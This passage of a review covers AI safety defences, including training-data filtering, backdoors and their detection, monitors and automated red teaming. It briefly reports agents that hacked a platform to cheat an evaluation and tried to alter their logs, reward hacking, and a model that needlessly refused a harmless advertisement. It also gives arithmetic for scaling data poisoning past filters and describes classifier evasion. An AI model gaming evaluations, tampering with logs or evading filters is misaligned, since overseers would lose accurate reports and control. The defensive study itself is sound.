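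To test whether the models would revert, the researchers fine-tuned them on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All the models stayed close to their post-trained rates. This shows little about the model with good examples, because post-training had not changed its rates. The model with bad examples is more informative, because post-training had changed its rates a lot and the extra fine-tuning did not reverse the change. This counts against the elasticity theory, at least for harmless fine-tuning.

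These results measure which of two options a model says it would choose, not what it does in a real task. Stories about kindly AI companions helped much less than the targeted documents, perhaps because most of their words were about plot and scenery. The extra text also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. OLMo 2 7B, a public model that was not trained on the extra text, chose the bad action only 8% of the time when given the same instruction. Other improvements to training may therefore work as well, and nobody knows how much the good examples would add to them.

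### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

Some datasets change a model's behaviour even though nothing in them looks suspicious. For example, fine-tuning on harmless-looking text that never mentions pandas can make a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects without training the model. Their method has three steps:

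1. Run the untrained model on each example in the dataset and record its activations at the last token.
2. Average these activations over all the examples, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of the average to its activations, and see how its answers change.

The method replaces an activation a with a + αh, where h is the average activation over the dataset and α sets the strength. If the dataset has two examples with activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), the average is (2, 2). With α = 0.5, the method adds (1, 1) to every activation in that layer.

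The researchers tested four datasets on Qwen3-14B, each designed to promote one answer. The table shows how often the model gave that answer.

| Promoted answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a language model's review found nothing wrong with any of these datasets, so even a rough warning is useful. The forecast took about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning for this model and about 10% for Gemma 3 12B. But it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Fine-tuning on neutral data also made the model almost stop naming New York, so the method missed an effect of fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues also report the best result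 from a range of strengths, and a developer who does not yet know the outcome would have no obvious way to choose a strength.

This method would be much harder to use on a pre-training corpus. Every example in the test datasets promoted the same answer, and the researchers acknowledge that mixed data would be more difficult. If 250 documents out of a million are poisoned, they contribute only 0.025% of the average. The developer also has to know which behaviour to test for and, for a backdoor, the trigger.

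### The cost in capability

Filtering a subject out of the training data also makes the model less useful for legitimate work on that subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general knowledge, but they would be less useful to a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material and give only trusted users access. This would work because the model can still use information in its prompt.

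Adding text lowers test scores less, though it still lowers them. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. They trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of the drop was due to chance. Li, Tang and colleagues found almost no loss from adding verdicts, with an average of 46.8% on six tests compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model.

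Another drawback is needless refusal. Maini and colleagues reported no increase in refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. But when Li, Tang and colleagues tried ordinary requests, the same model refused to help with an advertisement for nappies, on the grounds that the product was for children.

### Filters and planted documents

A filter faces a harder task when someone is trying to get past it. Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into a crawl and the developer's filter catches 90% of them. About 25 survive. In the largest poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor and 100 were not, so 25 would probably fail. The attacker's remedy is to publish more:

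documents needed = 250 / (1 − share caught)

| Share caught | Documents needed for 250 to survive |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

By the earlier estimate, an attacker would need to post 6,300 website comments to plant 250 documents. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would raise that number to 63,000, which is a real obstacle for an attacker who writes by hand but a modest one for an attacker who posts automatically. To stop attackers who can publish on that scale, a filter would have to catch nearly everything.

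The 90% assumption is also generous. Li, Tang and colleagues tested classifiers on openly harmful answers. The best one caught 91.3%, while the one that Maini and colleagues had released caught 70.2%. Poisoned text does not have to look harmful. The documents that planted a malicious command in an agent read like software manuals, which a filter for harmful content is unlikely to flag. One attacker's documents are also likely to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If the filter is public, the attacker can test drafts against it before posting.

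False alarms are also a problem. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a billion clean documents, the 225 poisoned ones it catches are mixed in with 10 million harmless ones. The developer can discard them all, but nobody can read through them to discover the attack. Mistakes probably matter less when filtering for dangerous knowledge, because a few stray documents are unlikely to teach a model a whole specialised subject.

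Data provenance records could help with what filters miss. They list where each document came from, when the crawler copied it and how software later changed it. If a developer learns that an attacker controlled a website in March, they can use the records to find which documents to remove and which models were already trained on them. Developers can also use the records to limit how much text any one source contributes. But the records cannot show that a source is trustworthy, and a poisoned comment on a respectable news site would be listed as coming from that site.

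Maini and colleagues propose a simpler measure, a safety report card for each published dataset. It shows how the documents score for harmfulness and how often phrases from 14 categories of harmful content occur per million tokens. This would help a developer choose between datasets, but it describes what the documents contain, not where they came from. It would also be unlikely to reveal a small poisoning attack. In the poisoning experiments, 250 documents made up fewer than two of every million tokens in the largest model's training data.

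### Reasons to keep some toxic text

Removing all toxic text from a corpus can make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text, but up to a point they also responded better to attempts to correct them.

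The proposed explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions available, so their directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap for concept i as

entanglement = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Two directions at right angles score 0, and two at 60 degrees score 0.5. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as they became more common. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs them too. In the larger models, the evidence for this was weaker. Probes recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately in the model with the most 4chan data.

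The effect on correction was much larger. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the two tests. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
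| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the last row overstates the advantage. But weak steering of that model gave both less toxicity and better predictions than strong steering of the clean one. The benefit mostly levelled off or shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. There is little evidence that the 4chan data helps against jailbreaks. When both models were strongly steered, an automated attack worked on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

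This does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies removed different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Their explanation fits the results of Maini and colleagues, whose model became less safe when they trained it on only the safest pages. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by filtering out both kinds of text, separately and together, in otherwise identical models.

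Keeping toxic text in the pre-training data makes less sense for a developer that releases a model's weights, because anyone can run the model without the correction, and it is then more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### What developers disclose

Developers have said little about how they use these methods. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pre-training data. None had explained what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues still described the model by Maini and colleagues as the only publicly available one with safety measures built into its pre-training. Companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given filter was meant to remove dangerous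 knowledge, offensive language or planted text. Success with one is little evidence of success with the others.

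## What can protect a model that has already been trained?

A company that deploys a model can rarely repeat the model's pre-training and may know little about the training data. It can still change the model's weights, inspect the model for hidden behaviour, and control what the model receives and what its output can do. Limits on an agent's actions are the most dependable protection against a backdoor that makes the agent run a malicious command, because they can block the command even if nobody knows the backdoor exists.

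### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A capability test measures a model's average performance on a fixed set of questions. If a share q of the questions contain the trigger, a poisoned model's score is

score = (1 − q) × score without the trigger + q × score with it

If none of the questions contain the trigger, q is 0 and the backdoor has no effect on the score. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pre-training, while a clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the agents poisoned with declarations got the first token of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

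Testing the model with more requests helps very little. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Even a test that includes the trigger might not reveal the planted command, because the rare trigger made the largest model produce it in only 1.8% of samples. Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it is an arbitrary string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible strings of ten tokens.

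### Pruning and retraining

Pruning deletes parts of a model to try to remove a backdoor. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) recommended it as a promising defence against an attack on the small models of the time. The attacker added a task to pre-training that made the model produce a fixed list of numbers whenever a trigger appeared. If a company's fine-tuning did not remove this association, the attacker could use the trigger to control the finished classifier's answer, whatever the company had trained it to classify.

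Pruning can disable a backdoor by deleting neurons that respond to its trigger. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's running computation. Suppose a neuron's vector is (1, 0) and its activation is 8 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. It adds (8, 0) on triggered inputs and nothing on others, so deleting it disables the backdoor without affecting other inputs. If the neuron also has an activation of 2 on legal documents, deleting it changes how the model handles those too.

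Microsoft's Lazarus attack hides a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons that are almost never active, so deleting such neurons might work against it. Deletion seems less promising against a backdoor learned from pre-training text. Shone and Dunlap report that models store facts across many neurons, and Hu and colleagues suspect that their agents learned the planted command as something like a fact. Removing the command could then mean deleting many neurons that the model also uses for other tasks.

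A defender can choose neurons more carefully by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that researchers had given backdoors or other bad behaviour, and the neurons that differed helped an auditor find what the models had learned from fine-tuning. However, the comparison only shows what changed after the base model was trained, so it may miss a backdoor that the base model already had from its pre-training data. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, which makes it harder to delete a planted behaviour without damaging something else.

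Retraining works best when the defender knows what to train against. The poisoning experiments showed that clean training can nearly eliminate a backdoor if it discourages the planted behaviour, but can otherwise leave it intact. Guessing the wrong triggers may even make matters worse, because a model penalised for the bad behaviour only on false triggers can reduce its loss by learning to respond to the true trigger more precisely. Evan Hubinger and colleagues observed this in *Sleeper Agents*.

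### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as a person's address or how to attack a computer network. A simple version minimises

loss = loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes the model to predict the unwanted text badly. The formula rewards bad predictions, which a model can produce without losing the underlying knowledge. It might learn to recognise the forbidden subject and then disrupt its own answer.

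Shone and Dunlap studied publicly released models that had undergone unlearning to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor. The topic of cybersecurity presumably acts as the trigger, and the planted behaviour is a failure to answer correctly.

The usual multiple-choice test cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. A model that has lost the facts scores about 25% on four-option questions, but so does a model that retains them and picks letters at random. A score of 5% would be evidence that the knowledge remains, since a model can hardly avoid the right answer so consistently without identifying it.

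Hidden knowledge can return with little effort, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. Unlearning can still help a company that keeps its weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model, because users can then attack only through prompts. It gives much less protection once people can download the weights.

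It is similarly hard to measure whether a model has unlearned a memorised passage. If unlearning only lowers the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 0.99 to 0.90, a developer who checks 30 samples will probably not see the passage, but an attacker who takes several hundred probably will. The developer should therefore calculate the passage's probability directly, and also check near copies and other prompts.

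### Searching for an unknown trigger

A model can memorise poisoned text like any other training text, so it may leak the documents that planted its backdoor. A scanner that Microsoft described in 2026 uses this to detect backdoored language models at scale. It first gets the model to produce memorised text, then tests fragments of that text for signs that they act as triggers. One sign is that a fragment makes the model give nearly the same output to very different prompts.

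This reduces an impossible search to a list of candidates. The method requires access to the weights and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. It is less suited to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs each time.

A scanner may not need to find the exact trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, file paths containing "anthropic" worked about equally well whether or not they had appeared in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 samples for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of those with familiar ones. This makes blocking particular paths less effective, but it gives a scanner more chances to find an input that triggers the attack. The scanner could still misclassify such a path as harmless, because requests containing it often call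 for an installation command anyway.

### Reading activations

A monitor that reads a model's activations during use doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. When a real input contains the trigger, the monitor can look for signs of the behaviour that follows. The simplest monitor is a probe, which multiplies the activation by a chosen direction:

score = activation · direction

For an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the score is 5. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a cutoff.

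Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is when an agent gets a high score without properly doing its task. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, compared activations on simple invented code examples to find a direction associated with cheating. The probes caught cases that another language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and they worked on data unlike their training examples. A probe needs very little extra computation, whereas having a second model read everything an agent writes is slow and expensive.

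Goodfire's setting was easier than backdoor detection in that it provided plenty of examples. The behaviour appeared in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, whereas a backdoor may appear once in a million requests. A poisoned agent may also have no internal sign of wrongdoing. Hu and colleagues' documents presented the attacker's command as a routine installation step, so a probe for cheating or deception could miss it. Running that probe on their poisoned agents would show whether it does.

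Another approach turns activations into readable sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

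The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − reconstruction error / variance of the activations

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the error divided by the variance, so an error of 3 and a variance of 10 give an FVE of 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6–0.8, up from about 0.3–0.4 before the joint training. Each description therefore still leaves out a substantial part of the activation, which could include signs of a backdoor.

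The descriptions have helped to find a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In a separate test, automated auditors were better at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved when they had these descriptions, and they could succeed without seeing the data that caused the misbehavior. This would help a company that has downloaded a model from a publisher it does not fully trust.

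The main failure is that descriptions can contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A human auditor can treat such a description as a lead and check it, but an automatic monitor that blocks requests has to act on it at once.

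Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, but that its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says they are becoming more necessary because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

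In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda argues that reading a model's activations has problems as serious as those of testing its behaviour. Concepts overlap inside a model and the tools make errors, so finding no sign of deception cannot justify great confidence that there is none. Nanda still considers interpretability worthwhile. An alarm from an activation monitor is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

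### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier can also work outside the model, checking requests before the model sees them and answers before the user does. Checking answers helps against unfamiliar jailbreaks, since a harmful answer may be recognisable even when the request was disguised. The downside of using a classifier depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is hostile. A classifier flags 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These are the expected results for a million requests:

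| Kind of request | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

There are about ten false alarms for each hit, so only 9% of flagged requests are hostile. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one hit and leave the false alarms unchanged. To get one false alarm per hit, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.01%.

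A second, slower classifier could examine only the flagged requests. If it also catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, about 98 attacks and 10 harmless requests remain flagged. This assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If they learned from similar examples, both may wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry question.

Blocking one harmless request in a thousand may be acceptable for a chatbot. It is more disruptive for an agent that takes many steps per task. If the classifier checks each of 100 steps and has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt

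1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

of harmless tasks.

Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce this risk by limiting attempts and suspending accounts that trigger repeated alarms, but an attacker can open new accounts or practise on a similar system.

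Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example of this defence. Red teamers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. A participant in a later public challenge found one for an updated version. Simpler filters are much easier to avoid. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a filter that only looks for certain words is fragile, because attackers can change the script, language, word boundaries or invisible characters while keeping the meaning. They recommend converting text to a standard form, then combining a check on its meaning with controls on what the model can do afterwards.

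### Limiting what an agent can do

A backdoor that attacks a computer has to produce an action, whatever its trigger, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. Their planted command relies on a download, which fails if the agent's environment blocks unknown servers. The block works the same way if a prompt injection or a mistake causes the download. Errors in the model's commands offer little protection, since another model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger would have run as written.

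Companies can limit actions in several ways:

- A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment, with no access to the user's other files and restricted access to the internet.
- Least privilege gives the agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises emails, for example, can have permission to read them but not to send any.
- An approved list lets the agent use only certain commands, packages or websites.
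- Human confirmation makes the agent wait for a person's approval before a risky action, such as a payment.

An incident in October 2026 shows why such limits are useful when the cause of an attack is unknown. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's downloads folder that instructed a coding agent to install a malicious package. The company could not work out how the file got there, but says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

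Limits can fail because their software has flaws. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a vulnerability that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents let marketplaces approve one exact version of a plugin by its identifier. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it, so an attacker could get different code to run. An ordinary software update can fully repair a flaw like this, unlike the weaknesses inside a model.

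Capable agents may also look for ways around their limits. Goodfire reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026 while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Some tried to alter the logs of what they had done. A company should therefore store an agent's logs where the agent cannot change them.

Harm that uses only permitted actions is harder to prevent. A coding agent must be able to write code, and a backdoor could make it add a subtle security flaw suited to each project. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command and leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could teach this more flexible behaviour as durably. A sandbox would protect the developer's computer while the agent wrote the flawed code, but not the customers who later ran it. They would depend on code review and security testing.

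Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. Without internet access, it cannot read current documentation or install new packages. A short list of approved commands stops it from handling unusual tasks, while a long one may include a command that can run unapproved programs. As Trent observes, coding agents normally inherit all of the developer's privileges, which is convenient because nobody has to decide in advance what the agent will need.

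Human confirmation has the same trade-off. A person who approves 50 actions a day may stop reading them carefully long before the first malicious one appears. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse or that reach outside the sandbox keeps the number manageable. Even then, a planted installation command may look normal to the reviewer, so it is safer to check the server's address against an approved list automatically.

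### Matching weaknesses to layers

Protecting one part of a system may not protect another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of private information, which can leak from the weights, the prompt, a document store or the logs. Preventing memorisation doesn't help if an application retrieves documents that the user has no right to see. The table shows which layer to rely on first for each weakness and what remains exposed.

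| Weakness | First layer to rely on | Main measures | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised text | Around the model | Output filters, limits on repeated queries | The text stays in the weights |
| Social bias | Inspection | Compare answers to paired prompts, restrict use in decisions about people | Fine-tuning and prompting reduce it unevenly |
| Invented packages, predictable passwords | Around the model | Approved packages, proper random generators | Someone has to review new packages |
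| Backdoor that runs a command | Around the model | Sandbox, least privilege, approved servers | Flaws in the controls |
| Backdoor that alters text or code | Inspection | Trigger search, activation monitors, code review | No reliable way to rule one out |
| Jailbreak | Around the model | Input and output classifiers, supported by deeper refusal training | Repeated attempts and false alarms |
| Prompt injection | Around the model | Least privilege and confirmation, supported by training on the instruction hierarchy | False information can still mislead the agent |
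| Safety lost in fine-tuning | Weights | Add safety examples, then repeat the safety tests | Recovery may be incomplete |

A company that downloads a model can add all the outer controls itself, even if it distrusts the publisher, but someone who downloads the same model to misuse it can leave them out.

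## Why do attacks written by language models become alike?

Developers often test protections like these with automated red teaming, in which one language model, the attacker, writes attacks on another, the defender. The attacker can write far more attacks than a team of people can, but many may be versions of the same idea. One possible reason is the attacker's prior, which makes some kinds of attack much more probable than others before red teaming begins. Another is reinforcement learning, because an attacker rewarded for each success may concentrate on whatever has already worked.

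### The attacker's prior

The models that write attacks have usually been through post-training, which tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this effect to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Training on such ratings makes a model more likely to write familiar text.

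To measure the bias, they used a public dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and calculated how probable each answer was under a base model. They then fitted this formula, leaving out a noise term:

helpfulness = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

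If raters ignored typicality, α would be 0. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, so raters favoured typical answers. However, equally correct answers can differ in quality, and some typical ones may have been clearer as well as more familiar.

Zhang and colleagues also asked versions of one model from successive stages of training to continue poems, and scored each version's diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between its answers. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference optimisation 10.8%. Typicality bias in people's ratings can explain only the second drop, because supervised fine-tuning does not use ratings. The first drop was larger, although part of it may be due to the base model often straying from the task. Fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes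 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can be more varied than the text it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and used them to compare models. They tested more than 70 models, according to the Allen School (2026), the computer science school at the University of Washington. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was 71–82%. In an example that The Decoder describes, 25 models answered one creative prompt 50 times each, and two clusters dominated the 1,250 answers.

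Those percentages probably overstate how often models express the same idea. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out, any two sensible answers to one prompt share a language, a topic and a style, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. The similarity score was only a modest guide to whether two answers expressed the same idea. These studies also examined poems and chat answers rather than attacks, so they give a reason to expect a narrow range of attacks but do not measure that range.

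### Which strategies training can make common

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose an attacker uses strategy A 20% of the time and strategy B 2% of the time, and both always succeed and earn a reward of 1. Everything else it tries fails and earns 0.

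| Strategy | Before training | After, with β = 0.5 | After, with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 61.4% | 90.9% |
| B | 2% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| All others | 78% | 32.4% | under 0.1% |

Training makes both successful strategies more common, but A remains ten times as common as B because the reward multiplies the probabilities of equally successful strategies by the same number.

Typicality bias would make the ratio more extreme. It adds α × log(old probability) to the reward, which raises the old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, that power is 2, and a ratio of ten to one becomes a hundred to one. In red teaming, the reward usually comes from a classifier, so people's typicality bias would mostly enter earlier, when a developer trained the model that later became the attacker.

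Small differences in success rate can also have a large effect on which strategies the model uses. Suppose strategy A succeeds 60% of the time and strategy B 50%. With β = 0.05, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of exp(0.10 / 0.05), or about 7.4. A strategy that works half the time could therefore become rare because another works slightly more often.

The formula assumes that training takes every possible attack into account. In practice, the attacker learns only from the attacks it happens to write. If it uses a strategy once in 1,000 attacks, the probability that the strategy appears in a group of 16 is

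1 − (1 − 0.001)^16 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

In the other 98.4% of groups, training cannot reward the strategy, however well it would have worked. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same problem in training models for maths and coding, where repeated attempts at a task tend to follow the same approach and better approaches go undiscovered.

Writing more attacks helps find strategies that are only moderately rare. With 96 groups of 16, a strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once, though it would appear only once or twice on average. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 would have less than a 4% chance of appearing in 36,864 attacks, the number the attacker wrote in each training run described below. Its probability may rise during training if the attacker learns from similar attacks, but the strategy isn't rewarded directly until it appears.

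### How the reward favours successful attacks

A common way to train an attacker is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the reinforcement learning that strengthened backdoors in the experiment by Lai and colleagues, it favours attempts that score above their group's average. Here a group consists of attacks on the same harmful request, and a judge gives each one a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An attack's advantage determines how strongly training favours or discourages it:

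advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

These are the advantages in a group of 16:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A lone success has a large advantage, so an attacker can learn quickly from a rare strategy once it has written one successful example. But the formula doesn't measure how different the attacks are, so eight successful near-copies get the same advantages as eight successes with nothing in common. If all 16 attacks succeed, the advantages are zero, so the attacker has no incentive to try anything new on that request.

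### A measured loss of diversity

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether attacks become more alike during co-training, as an earlier study of a method called AdvGRPO had reported. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker learned from two batches of its own attacks, and the defender then learned to refuse some of the requests it had failed to refuse. Each batch contained 16 attacks for each of the same 96 harmful requests. The attacker was rewarded only for success.

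After each attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. An encoder, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converted each attack into such a list. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares these distances before and after training:

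ADR = average distance after training / average distance before training

The calculation compares only attacks on the same request, then combines the results for all requests. If the average distance falls from 0.30 to 0.19, ADR is 0.19 / 0.30 = 0.63, so the attacks have lost 37% of their original spread. An ADR above 1 means that they have become more varied.

The table shows the results of three training runs. Success is the share of the 26 requests for which the attacker's first attempt worked on the original, untrained defender.

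| Run | ADR after round 4 | ADR after round 8 | ADR after round 12 | Success before training | Success after round 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

Diversity rose before it fell. ADR rose to 1.41 after one attacker update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second, so a developer who stopped at that point would have concluded that training had made the attacks more varied. Tracking only the attacker's success would have missed the later narrowing, because the attacker kept getting better at defeating the original defender.

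Part of the measured decline comes from length. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and the encoder tended to place longer attacks closer together even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The decision to stop training also came after the results fell below a target of 0.75, which may make the final figures look slightly more conclusive than they are.

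The attacker's choice of strategy changed too. Hypothetical framing, which presents a harmful request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 7–8% of attacks at the start of the three runs to 41–74% at the end. The prior therefore did not determine which strategy would prevail. At a probability of 7%, hypothetical framing had a 69% chance of appearing in any group of 16, so training had many successes to reward. A much rarer strategy might have worked just as well but never appeared, leaving training nothing to reward.

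A change of strategy does not fully explain the narrowing, however. At the end of the first run, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successful attacks. In the third run, four strategies each accounted for 17% to 32%, yet the final ADR was the same as in the first. Attacks can evidently become more alike within each strategy even when the attacker still uses several.

### Where the narrowing begins

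A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compares three versions of the training with the same attacker and defender models. One repeated the co-training, one kept the defender unchanged, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The last column gives the share of all test attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

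| Version | ADR after 12 attacker updates | ADR after 24 | ADR first below 0.75 | Success after 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-training | 0.891 | 0.552 | Update 16 | 83.7% |
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | Update 10 | 67.3% |
| Co-training, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | Update 19 | 53.4% |

Against a fixed defender, the attacks became alike sooner, but by the end they were about as diverse as under ordinary co-training. Updating the defender therefore seems to delay the loss of diversity without preventing it. The attacker with half the learning rate kept its diversity longer partly because it had learned less. After 12 updates, 16.3% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50.0% under ordinary co-training.

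Tava used these runs, along with records from the first study, to examine six possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defender learns to refuse most attacks, leaving few that work | Training against a fixed defender | Attacks narrowed sooner, so an adapting defender is not necessary |
| Some kinds of attack work better, even on an unchanging defender | Success of attacks that resemble earlier successes | They succeeded more often in every version |
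| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Spread of successful attacks compared with all attacks | Successful attacks were more alike from the start |
| Each update uses a random selection of at most 512 attacks | Selected attacks compared with the rest | Almost no difference |
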